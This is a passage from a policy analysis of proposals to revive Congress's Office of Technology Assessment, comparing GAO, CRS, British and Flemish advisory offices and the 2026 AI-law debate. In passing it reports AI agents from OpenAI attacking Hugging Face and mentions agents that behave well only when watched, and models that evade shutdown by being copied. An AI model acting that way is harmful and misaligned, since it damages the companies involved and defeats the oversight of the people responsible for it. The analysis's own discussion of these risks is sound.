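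The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that many of the doubts, particularly among conservatives, were about the old model: whether it had worked, whether it suited Congress's present needs, and whether OTA's political baggage would follow a new office. Takano's bills addressed some of these doubts, but the funding requests did not, because they would have kept the old rules. The two campaigns were also badly timed in 2019, as the $6 million had been stalled for three months when Takano and Tillis introduced the bill that might have reassured skeptics about how the office would spend the money.

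Some former opponents of OTA changed their minds. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had spoken against the office in the House, told Cahlink that he had been "rather dimwitted on science" at the time. But Inglis had left Congress years earlier.

### What stopped each attempt

Before 2019, the floor amendments failed because a majority of the House voted against them. Open opposition is harder to find after that. The $6 million failed partly because the budget process kept it from a House vote, and partly because a Senate committee preferred first to wait and then to build up GAO. The 2024 and 2025 requests went to a Republican-controlled subcommittee, whose majority by 2025 wanted to shrink Congress's existing source of technology assessments.

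The bills failed mostly because Congress was indifferent to them. Some of this apparent indifference may have been quiet opposition, since a committee chair can ignore a bill without giving a reason. But partisan hostility cannot be the whole explanation, because the bills failed under Democratic and Republican majorities in both chambers. The clearest case is the 2022 bill, whose 32 sponsors were all Democrats. Democrats controlled both chambers, and a Democrat chaired the committee that received the bill, but the committee took no action in the eleven months it had.

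## What GAO and CRS already do

The most serious objection to the 2026 bill is that Congress already has a technology office inside GAO, and CRS answers its quick questions. This objection was weak in 1995, seven years before GAO published its first technology assessment, but it is much stronger now.

### GAO's science team

In 2018 Congress's appropriators encouraged GAO to expand its scientific work, and in January 2019, according to GAO, its head ordered the creation of the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). GAO had been producing about one technology assessment a year. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 that GAO has published or started since 2019, about six a year. OTA produced perhaps 15 to 20 full assessments in a normal year.

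Eight of the 44 have AI in their titles. Five cover particular uses, such as drug development and cybersecurity, and three cover generative AI more broadly. None of the titles mentions AI agents. The list also includes fusion energy and several kinds of biotechnology, which the bill's sponsors name among their reasons for wanting a new office.

GAO planned to increase STAA from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service. The team had more than 100 staff by 2021, according to *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021). GAO's latest budget request has no separate figures for the team. But GAO's whole budget for fiscal 2026 comes to about $269,000 per employee, so a team of 100 would cost about $27 million a year, more than four times the $6 million that supporters have usually requested for a revived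 OTA. This estimate is rough because the headcount is five years old.

Not everyone on GAO's science and technology team does the kind of work OTA did. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* says the team also oversees federal research programs, writes guides to managing complex projects and develops data tools for auditors.

The team's shorter products include two-page explainers called Science & Tech Spotlights and a new series of papers on emerging trends. The first trend paper, in 2025, covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered brain implants, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital debris. GAO's experts also brief members and comment on draft bills, much as the new office's staff would. Dodaro (2025) told senators that the science team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations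 in a year. That is about one for every six members, so most members either do not want this help or do not know they can get it. Graves and Lips (2021) thought many congressional offices did not know what the team could do.

Brown says at least 95% of GAO's resources go to requests from Congress and to mandates, which are studies Congress orders in legislation. Mandates make up about half of the ongoing work and take priority over other work. GAO also works regularly for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90% of the standing committees. A new member with no committee to lead is therefore in a weak position to get a study, as such a member was under the 1972 Act.

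### A GAO assessment of generative AI

Around mid-2023, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Gary Peters, asked GAO to assess the possible harms of generative AI, including its effects on the environment. Markey's office describes the request in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). Peters then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, which probably helped their request. GAO started work that November and published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on April 22, 2025. The study took about 17 months, and the senators received it nearly two years after their request.

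GAO seems to have worked mainly from existing estimates, and few good ones were available. Most covered only the electricity used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions. Estimates of water use were scarce, and companies generally did not report the details. Data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2022, and the International Energy Agency expected 6% in 2026, but GAO could not tell how much of this was for generative AI. GAO also described five risks to people and society, including unsafe systems that give false information or help someone do harm. It found these risks hard to assess definitively because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information private.

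For the environmental effects, GAO offered policymakers three options: leave things as they are, improve data collection and reporting, or encourage more efficient models and equipment. For the effects on people, the options were to change nothing, encourage developers to use existing guidelines for managing risk, or promote shared standards. GAO gave drawbacks for each option. Better reporting, for instance, would help policymakers decide what to address, but companies might refuse to release figures they regard as trade secrets.

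Nearly all of GAO's examples are voluntary. A senator who wanted to require companies to report their energy use would learn from the assessment that the information was missing, which is useful, but would get little help deciding which figures to require or how to check them. In February 2024, more than a year before the assessment came out, Markey introduced a bill to develop standards for measuring AI's environmental effects. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the 2026 bill, was among those who introduced the 2024 bill in the House. When the assessment appeared, Markey cited it as further support for the 2024 bill.

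A revived OTA might not have done better. The old office also set out options without choosing among them, and its full assessments took 18 to 24 months. At the pace of the generative AI study, an assessment of AI agents requested today would appear in the fall of 2028, and OTA would probably have taken about as long. A new office might be better able to get information because the 1972 Act lets the Board issue subpoenas, but the Board would need votes from both parties to demand an AI company's figures.

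GAO's next broad study of AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was useful to a different audience. Published in May, it is a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI. GAO searched the literature and interviewed, surveyed and met with experts from government, universities, industry and nonprofit groups. It then sorted the factors that affect competitiveness under four headings: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. An analyst using the framework chooses which outcomes matter, finds ways to measure them, analyzes the data and develops policy options.

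This is a sensible procedure, but someone else still has to do the analysis before a member of Congress can know whether the United States is ahead. GAO was asked for a framework rather than a ranking.

### What CRS can offer on AI

CRS is much faster than GAO and often answers within days. A House member's staff could ask it how a draft bill defines an AI agent, which laws already apply and what other bills have proposed.

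The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has to cover every subject Congress deals with. Within science alone, its *Science and Technology Issues in the 116th Congress* (2019) covers subjects including biomedical research, climate, defense, energy, information technology and space. For each subject, it provides short analyses of several policy issues and lists a CRS expert to contact. This is a good introduction for busy staff members, but an analyst who has to follow AI policy for all of Congress is unlikely to have time to examine a developer's safety tests in detail.

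The Federation of American Scientists, which supports the bill, argues that CRS must provide quick information on every legislative topic, whereas the new office could specialize in technology. Congress could also address this by paying CRS to hire more specialists. They would work for an agency that members already call, an advantage OTA never fully achieved.

### The 2019 review

Congress has paid for one independent study of whether GAO and CRS give it enough scientific advice. In 2018 it directed CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management. The Academy was asked to describe the scientific advice available within Congress, assess whether a separate office like OTA was needed, and determine whether such an office would duplicate existing work. CRS had a clear interest in the answer, but Congress chose the questions and five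 Academy fellows wrote the conclusions.

The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) compares the help Congress needed with the help it was getting, and divides that help into six types. It draws on interviews with 127 people, including members of Congress and their staffs, former OTA employees, officials at GAO and CRS, outside academics and European officials.

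| Type of help | Time needed | Who provided it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | One hour to three weeks | CRS |
| Contact with outside experts | Ongoing | Modest gap |
| Personal advice from experts | Ongoing | CRS, with a modest gap |
| Short and medium-term reports | One to 12 months | CRS and GAO in part, with a modest gap |
| Technology assessments | 12 to 24 months | GAO |
| Reports on emerging technologies | Six to 18 months | Nobody |

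By this account, Congress already had both of the 2026 bill's main services. CRS provided quick answers, like the two-week answers in the bill, and GAO was doing full assessments. The bill's other provisions fit the gaps better. It would require reports on emerging trends, which would address the largest gap, although GAO's trend papers now cover some of the same ground. It would also bring in experts on leave from universities and companies, who could advise members personally and introduce them to others in their fields.

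This is probably the best evidence against the bill, but it is seven years old. The panel did its interviews before generative AI became a major subject in Congress. It also asked mainly whether anyone provided each service, which is easier to establish than whether the service was good enough. An agency could answer every question about AI within a week without having anyone who can judge a technical claim.

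The panel considered three options: strengthening GAO and CRS, creating a separate agency, or strengthening the two agencies and adding a small advisory office. It rated each on how well it would meet Congress's needs, how hard it would be to carry out and how likely it was to last, giving the most weight to Congress's needs. It chose the third option. People often remember that the review advised building up GAO and CRS instead of reopening OTA, but forget that it also recommended the new office.

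That office would have had a different job from OTA's. The panel worried that Congress lacked the staff to use the advice it already received. A congressional science and technology adviser would therefore help committees hire their own scientific advisers and watch for emerging technologies. The adviser would lead a council to coordinate the work of GAO, CRS and the National Academies, an idea that the Tech CONNECT Act has revived in a somewhat different form.

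As Takano told appropriators in 2024, Congress followed the panel's advice to give GAO and CRS more money for science but did not create the recommended advisory office. The panel also wanted an independent evaluation two years after the changes took effect, but Takano was still asking for a follow-up study about four and a half years after the review. The panel's main proposal therefore remains untested, and the gaps it found may have grown or shrunk since.

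### Objections to relying on GAO

Before the review came out, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* called GAO's new STAA team the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA in 24 years, but said that Congress needed more expertise than the team could supply. The Federation of American Scientists now argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs. This is true of GAO as a whole but less so of STAA, whose assessments of technologies like fusion energy look at what they may do in the future.

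A better argument is that GAO's audit procedures may not suit its technology assessment team. Auditors check whether a program followed the law and spent its money well, and they need strict rules of evidence. Technology assessors often have to make a judgment before the evidence is complete. Graves and Lips reported that critics worried GAO's process for approving reports would get in the way of this work. The Academy's panel had far more confidence in GAO, but it also wanted the agency to change its policies to suit technology assessments.

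Graves and Lips proposed strengthening STAA rather than reopening OTA. They wanted STAA to have its own budget line and more independence in its research, so that it would relate to GAO roughly as CRS does to the Library of Congress. They also suggested hiring experts for short projects, which GAO already had the legal authority to do. If GAO has that authority, Congress does not need a new agency to bring in scientists on leave.

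The Foundation for American Innovation, which hosts their recommendations on its website, has since moved closer to OTA's supporters. In November 2026, its head signed the coalition's letter asking for money to reopen the office. The letter does not include each signer's reasons, but by then GAO had spent more than a year fighting large proposed cuts.

### The fight over GAO's budget

On June 26, 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut GAO's budget nearly in half (Roll Call, *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts*, 2025). GAO estimated that 2,200 employees could lose their jobs (Duffany, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, 2025). GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and might have to give up technology assessments. The technology assessment team, perhaps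 3% of GAO's staff, could thus disappear because of a cut aimed at the rest of the agency. GAO would presumably have protected its legally required audits first.

The dispute had little to do with technology. GAO had found that the Trump administration illegally withheld money Congress had approved, and the administration rejected GAO's authority to investigate. Tom Cole, the Republican who chaired the committee, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". But if GAO's figures are right, the work it chooses for itself takes up at most 5% of its resources, which can explain only a small part of a 49% cut. Democrats said Republicans were punishing GAO for its findings about the White House.

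Senate appropriators instead voted in July to keep GAO's funding at $811.9 million, as Roll Call reported in *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and the full Senate passed their bill in August. After a government shutdown that began on October 1, Congress enacted the Senate's figure on November 12.

The House committee tried again in May 2026, voting 34 to 28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). An amendment to add money for GAO failed 27 to 33, the Congressional Research Service reports. Senate Republicans answered in November with a draft that would give GAO the $860 million it had requested, Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

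| Fiscal year | House committee's figure for GAO | Senate's figure for GAO | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $415 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | $611.9 million | $860 million, in a draft | Stopgap law until December 11 |

GAO avoided the cut but still lost staff. Its appropriation has not risen since fiscal 2024, while pay and other costs have. More than 120 employees took early retirement or buyouts in a first round of offers, according to FedScoop. Even with $860 million, GAO expects to have about 10% fewer staff in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024. It reported over 1,100 instances of technical assistance to Congress in 2024 and over 640 in 2025. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a drop of about 40% suggests that members are getting less informal help as more of them have to vote on AI.

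Another stopgap funding law is the most likely outcome this month. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that it could last until February or March. Stopgap laws normally continue existing funding, so GAO would stay at $811.9 million for now, and a revived OTA would get nothing unless negotiators wrote in an exception. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began preparing a package that would combine a stopgap with the annual defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025, and Republicans are trying to confirm one before the new Congress begins.

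Democrats will take control of the House on January 3. They have opposed the cuts to GAO, so its science team, STAA, will probably be safer over the next two years than it was over the last two. That weakens the most urgent argument for a separate office. But STAA will still have no budget of its own, and a later majority angry about GAO's audits could put it at risk again.

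## Other designs for advising a legislature: the Tech CONNECT Act, a staff training office and Britain's parliamentary office

Congress has other options besides reviving OTA or leaving the work to GAO and CRS. Two other proposals from 2026 are more modest than the OTA bill. One would give members a single adviser, and the other would train their staff to use AI. Britain's Parliament has had a small science office since 1989, much longer than OTA lasted. The parliament of Flanders, in northern Belgium, closed a similar office after about twelve years.

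### An adviser chosen from CRS and GAO

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to study how biotechnology affects national security. In April 2025 the commission concluded that Congress needs its own lasting scientific support, and in July 2026 it was offering members draft bills to create that support. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor.

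Two committees, House Administration and Senate Rules, would recommend six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA, GAO's science team. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose one of them, without regard to party, as Advisor for a renewable five-year term. If the Advisor came from CRS, the deputy would have to come from STAA, and vice versa.

All six candidates would already know how Congress works, and the pairing should keep either agency from thinking the office belongs to the other. But a leading AI researcher at a university could not become Advisor without first taking a job at CRS or GAO. GAO, which is already losing staff, would also give up one of its senior people.

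The minority party would have no formal part in the final choice, so if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders could choose the Advisor alone. Removal would be even easier, because it would take only a resolution of either chamber. A House majority angry about a briefing could dismiss an Advisor whom the Senate wanted to keep, though only in a public vote. OTA's design is much safer because its director answers to a Board on which each party has half the votes.

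The text gives the Speaker and the president pro tempore 90 days to carry out "paragraph (2)", which deals with removing the Advisor. The drafters evidently meant paragraph (1), on appointment, so this reference also needs correcting.

### What the Advisor could do

Any member or committee could ask the Advisor's office for "education or an assessment" on a scientific subject. The office would also hold monthly briefings, lend staff to committees and help them recruit their own technology advisers. It would keep a database of science fellows (researchers who work temporarily in Congress), open positions and candidates. A committee working on AI agents could use the database to find a computer scientist already working in Congress.

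NSCEB's fact sheet describes the office mainly as a "central, nonpartisan hub". The staff would know what CRS and STAA could offer, pass each question to the right people, and do their own research only on questions that no other office covered. If the House member drafting a bill on AI agents called the Advisor, the question about the definition would probably go to CRS and the one about tests to STAA. This would help members who don't know whom to call, and GAO's small number of technical consultations suggests there are many. But if nobody at either agency could judge the tests, the Advisor's own staff would have to, and the draft doesn't indicate how many there would be.

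The legal text is also weaker on coordination than the fact sheet. It lists no duty to coordinate, and the Advisor could accept information offered by GAO, the Library of Congress and CBO but could not demand it. Executive agencies would have to provide whatever the Advisor requested unless a law prohibited it.

That power could be valuable for AI. If an executive agency had tested a company's model, the Advisor could ask for the results, though trade secret laws might keep the agency from sharing them. The draft sets no penalty for an agency that refuses. It also gives the Advisor no power over companies, which hold much of the information that GAO lacked in its study of generative AI.

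The monthly briefings are harder to justify. The fact sheet describes off-the-record sessions with experts from industry and academia, but the draft mentions only "leaders in technology industries", whom Congress already hears from often. Speakers may be franker off the record, but outsiders wouldn't hear any false claims and so couldn't correct them.

NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* calls the texts "discussion drafts" and a starting point. In July the commission listed the Tech CONNECT Act as available for introduction in both chambers and invited members to sponsor it. No member appears to have introduced it since.

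The Advisor and a restored OTA could legally coexist, because the draft leaves the 1972 Act unchanged and adds the new office's name next to OTA's in six places in existing law. In practice the two would probably compete. Both would answer members' questions and work with CRS and GAO, and appropriators who had just paid for an Advisor could say they had dealt with the problem. They did much the same in 2020, when they gave CRS and GAO more money instead of reviving OTA.

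A companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write STAA into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. GAO's head would appoint STAA's director after consulting congressional committees. The team would have to scan for emerging technologies and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyze. At GAO's average cost per employee, $13.4 million would pay for about 50 people, or half of STAA's 2021 staff. The commission wants to build on the team's existing work, so it presumably intends this money to add to STAA's current funding.

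The two drafts together come close to what the 2019 review recommended. They would also reduce the danger from GAO's budget fights, since STAA would have its own money. Tech FUTURES may be the more serious rival to the 2026 bill, because it would strengthen the agency that skeptics already prefer.

### Training staff to use AI

The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, has proposed an office with a different purpose: helping House members and staff use AI tools the House has approved. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for $1 million to create the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, as an independent, nonpartisan office of the House.

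In its first phase, C-TECH would have six employees, who would run training sessions, hold office hours, contact offices that had not asked for help, and write practical guides for members' offices and committees. Wilson gives no dates for later phases. The request was for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, but Congress is still operating under a stopgap funding law, so a new office would probably have to wait for a full-year funding law.

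The sum looks tight at about $167,000 per employee, since CBO expects to spend $233,000 per employee on salary and benefits, though trainers may well cost less than economists. The House has 441 members, including the nonvoting ones, so each of the six employees would have to cover about 74 offices, which is manageable if most need only a visit or two a year.

Wilson reports that staff in every training session say they feel behind and unsure of what the rules allow. Wilson runs such sessions and wants more of them, but members have said similar things. Norma Torres, the senior Democrat on the House's modernization subcommittee, said in Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026) that government is "all sort of scrambling". The House has an AI center, but Wilson says it has worked without dedicated staff or money. Microsoft has delivered the House's official training since February 2026, while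 the House rolls out Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft is unlikely to spend much of a training session on the tasks Copilot does badly.

C-TECH would do much less for the quality of laws. Staff who use an AI tool every day will learn that it sometimes invents facts, which will help them write rules for it, but not whether a developer's tests can detect an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching. Wilson argues that Congress cannot govern AI from a position of "institutional dependency", but even if the House learned to use commercial tools well, it would still depend on their developers for most of what it knew about the tools' risks.

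C-TECH could affect the case for the 2026 bill by changing what members need from the new office. A well-trained staff member could ask an AI tool whether a draft definition of an agent covers spam filters, and get a plausible answer in a minute. Members would then need the office less for simple, quick responses and more for checking the answers they already had, especially when a draft bill would regulate the company that made the tool.

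Otherwise the two offices would fit together easily. C-TECH would serve only the House, so the Senate would not have to agree on its design, although both chambers would have to pass the spending bill that paid for it. The subcommittee collected ideas in August to guide its work over the next few years, and it could recommend an office like C-TECH.

### Britain's short briefings

A group of British legislators founded the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. Their colleagues had complained for decades about the lack of specialist help. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)* (Mutebi, 2025) lists private companies' use of lie detectors among the subjects that worried them. POST began as a charity, with money from learned societies and scientific foundations. Parliament took over its funding in the early 1990s and made it permanent in 2000, according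 to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of European technology assessment offices.

POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of them in research, and serves both chambers, according to its head (Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). It belongs to the same department as the House of Commons Library, which answers thousands of members' questions a year. A board of legislators, outside scientists and officials meets about four times a year and advises on which subjects to cover. POST's *About our board* lists four members of the Lords and five of the Commons, three from Labour and one each from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Unlike that of OTA's Board, the board's membership roughly follows the balance of parties in Parliament, so the governing party has more seats than the opposition.

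POST's main product is the POSTnote, a review of the evidence on one subject in at most 3,600 words, plus a summary. Mutebi says a busy legislator should be able to read one over a cup of coffee. POST can produce about 30 major briefings a year, and each takes three to six months.

PhD students do most of the drafting, joining POST for 13 weeks with funding from outside research bodies. A POSTnote also takes 13 weeks to produce, after a public call for contributions. The student and a permanent supervisor settle the scope and read the literature in the first three weeks, hold no more than 15 interviews by week five, and finish a draft by week eight. Colleagues check it for impartiality. Outside experts, interested groups and the relevant government department then have ten working days to comment, and the head of POST approves the final version.

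The sponsors of the 2026 bill could learn from this, since a full assessment may take longer than the one year their bill allows for experts on leave. POST avoids the problem by limiting each study to what a visitor can finish during their stay. About 30 students a year, each staying three months, also give POST the equivalent of seven or eight full-time staff who are paid by someone else.

A POSTnote on AI agents begun today would probably appear between March and June 2027, more than a year before GAO would be likely to finish a full assessment. But the POSTnote would contain much less. Fifteen interviews are enough to identify the main disagreements, but not to settle a technical one.

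POST also does not make the kind of judgments that made OTA both useful and controversial. Its briefings contain no recommendations or conclusions of its own. A POSTnote on missile defense in 1984 could have reported that many physicists thought a near-perfect shield was unattainable, but POST could not have said so itself, as Carter did. This protects the office, but it leaves members to decide which experts to believe.

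POST's recent work on AI is practical and fairly narrow. POST's *Digital technologies* lists briefings on AI and employment (December 2025) and on data centers (March 2026). Between May 11 and July 16, 2026, POST published at least 15 briefings across all subjects. Nine were "rapid responses", a shorter format, including one on using AI to protect computer systems and one on software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. For broader questions, members can turn to the House of Commons Library, which offers introductions to AI safety and to the rules on AI, the latter in *AI regulation in the UK*.

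Members use POST's work. Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings that cited it from January to July 2025. He notes that committees often take facts from POST to support their own conclusions, so a citation doesn't prove that a briefing changed anyone's mind. POST also helped members and parliamentary staff reach outside experts more than 200 times in the first half of 2025.

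POST answers questions about its recent briefings but sends most others to the Library, because 13 people cannot keep up with every subject. An American version could leave those other questions to CRS. But the questions that the 2026 bill's sponsors care about often concern the wording of a draft law, and members of Congress need help with those more often than British legislators do, since British ministers introduce most of the bills that become law.

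Congress could set up an office like POST inside CRS instead of passing the 2026 bill. If Congress revived OTA, OTA's Board could adopt POST's methods.

### Why Flanders closed its office

The Flemish parliament founded its own office in July 2000 and later renamed it the Institute Society and Technology. EPTA describes an autonomous body with four to six researchers and a board of 16, half of them legislators from the various parties and half outside experts. It advised legislators and tried to interest the public through citizens' conventions, technology festivals and plays.

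In November 2010 the parliament's leadership asked a working group of politicians to review three of the bodies attached to parliament: the technology institute, a peace institute and a children's rights office. The Green party's representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the others had made up their minds too early. On October 24, 2011, the leadership decided to close the technology institute at the end of 2012.

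The official reason was that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better, much as OTA's opponents had argued in 1995. A committee of legislators and scientists, modeled on one in Catalonia, was supposed to take over the advisory work, but the Flemish parliament dropped that plan within months. The government moved the research, much of the budget and some of the jobs to VITO, a public research organization outside the legislature.

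The technology institute was the only one of the three bodies under review to close. *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality* (Van Oudheusden, 2013) points out that the working group met in private and that the press took more interest in the other two bodies. The institute had repeatedly avoided taking positions to look independent, yet it still had strong ties to parties on the left. *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, by Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, traces those ties to the 1980s, when trade unions and socialists demanded studies of new technology as a check on a business-minded government. Publishing neutral reports did not remove that association. The House bills to revive OTA have overwhelmingly Democratic sponsors, which could create a similar problem.

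Delvenne and colleagues also describe a failure in Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, that supports Goldman's argument about demand. From 1994, a science council there was responsible for assessing technology for the regional parliament and government. It completed four studies, never received a formal request from either, and gave up in 2002.

POST's place beside the Library may partly explain why it survived and the Flemish institute did not. POST is not a separate institution that a budget committee could abolish, and its short briefings reach members through a service they already use. Belonging to a larger body can also be a risk, as it was for STAA when House Republicans targeted GAO. The British and Flemish offices were both small and had legislators and experts on their boards, so neither feature explains the different outcomes. Two cases are too few to settle the question,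 and Flemish party politics alone may have been enough to close the institute.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Depth | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology (2026 bill) | Two weeks for quick responses | Quick responses and full assessments | Board split evenly between the parties, if the 1972 rule stays | $6 million or $20 million a year, depending on the request |
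| Tech CONNECT Advisor | Monthly briefings; no deadline for answers | Mostly referrals, with some research | Either chamber can remove the Advisor | Not stated |
| C-TECH | Regular training and office hours | No policy analysis | Nonpartisan office of the House | $1 million for the first phase |
| POST | Three to six months for a major briefing | Up to 3,600 words, without conclusions | Part of Parliament's staff, with a cross-party advisory board | About $3.6 million at CBO's rates |
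| Flemish institute | Varied by project | From short surveys to long studies with the public | Own board, half legislators and half experts | Four to six researchers, plus support staff |

The figure for POST is what 13 people would cost at CBO, including overheads. POST's real cost is certainly lower. A 2025 House of Commons job advertisement, *Physical Sciences and Digital Adviser*, offered £43,614 to £50,374, so 13 salaries at the top of that range would total about £655,000. EPTA says a reliable total is hard to give because Parliament provides POST's offices, computers and training centrally.

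With $6 million, the new office could have about 22 people. If 13 of them worked as POST does, they could publish perhaps 30 short briefings a year, provided the office could attract a supply of outside fellows. The other nine could handle quick responses. Nobody would be left for full assessments, but GAO already does those.

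## The 2026 debate on AI laws: what such an office could and could not add

Congress's handling of AI in the second half of 2026 is a good test of whether it needs its own technology office. Members had several serious proposals, and a series of alarming incidents gave them reasons to act. By early December they had still not agreed on a federal standard for the most powerful AI systems, and a lack of expertise was only part of the reason.

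### What Congress was asked to decide

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, the only Republican sponsor of the bill to revive OTA, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set the first federal safety rules for the most powerful systems. The same month Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident days earlier.

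Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) outlines a broader draft that other senators were negotiating. Each proposal depends on a technical question that few members could answer without help.

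| Proposal | What it would do | A question members would need answered |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require companies to disclose risks, accept independent reviews and report incidents; override state laws on AI development for three years | Can an outside reviewer measure the risk of a catastrophe? |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down powerful models, and let the government order it | Does a shutdown work if someone has already copied the model? |
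| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set up a federal testing program that covers loss of control | Which tests predict how a model will behave outside the test? |
| Senate draft | Give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | What precautions can a careful developer take today? |

On September 16, Reps. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer and eight colleagues wrote to House leaders after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called for legislation "before true catastrophes occur" and, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Seven of the ten signers were Democrats, and two, Beyer and Obernolte, sponsored the OTA bill six weeks later.

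This last point is evidence that a lack of expertise was not the main thing holding Congress back. If committees had finished with dozens of bills, the next step was for leaders to schedule votes, and they did not want to. The day before the letter, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate". President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax". Roll Call reports that John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote.

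By September 18, the House had left Washington early and would not return until after the midterm elections (McDaniel 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Ten days later, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a weak one on electricity costs. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

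An office of 22 people would not have changed Trump's mind or given Congress more time. Nor could it have settled whether federal law should override state laws, which is largely a dispute about who should hold power. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed an override if the federal standard was weak. But part of the disagreement was about facts. Johnson thought the warnings were overstated, the ten signers did not, and a member who was unsure had no independent account of what the incidents showed. An outside assessment might have been useful to a senator like Thom Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out the first rules itself.

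Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers in January, and thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trump could still veto one, so its supporters will need either his agreement or many Republican votes to override him.

### Advisers, lobbyists and draft laws

Members already had advice available, including from lobbyists. According to Moran, who wants OTA revived, six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That comes to about 360 lobbyists, or 16 for each person the new office could hire with $6 million. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance on AI, because these lobbyists also work on taxes, competition law and many other issues.

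Think tanks offered free research. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, for example, compares AI laws in US states and abroad through June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals mostly failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A member of Congress who wanted to know what other governments had tried could have started with it, and an office that only repeated that comparison would add little.

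TechCongress, a fellowship program, also places technologists with some members and committees, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "a good start". A fellow can read a draft bill the afternoon it arrives and knows what the member wants from it. But a fellow works for one office, usually for a limited time, and members of the other party have no particular reason to trust what the fellow writes.

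AI companies have gone further and written proposed laws. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed it in June and found that the plan's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic gave lawmakers a complete draft bill in October. A company that builds these systems may well know more about them than anyone in Congress, so its draft deserves a careful reading, but the company also has an interest in the result.

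Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Politico that lawmakers need to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress", the Federation of American Scientists reports. Members seem to have lacked someone without a stake who could tell them which parts of this material were right.

### What members could see for themselves

Congress can also learn about a technology by using it. House staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The Senate approved chatbots only in March 2026, and FedScoop reports that its AI policy is not public. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices were still barred from using the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate. Caution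 makes sense for security, since an agent that can send email and open files could do real damage in a senator's office, but it also means that senators may vote on rules for AI agents without ever having seen one work.

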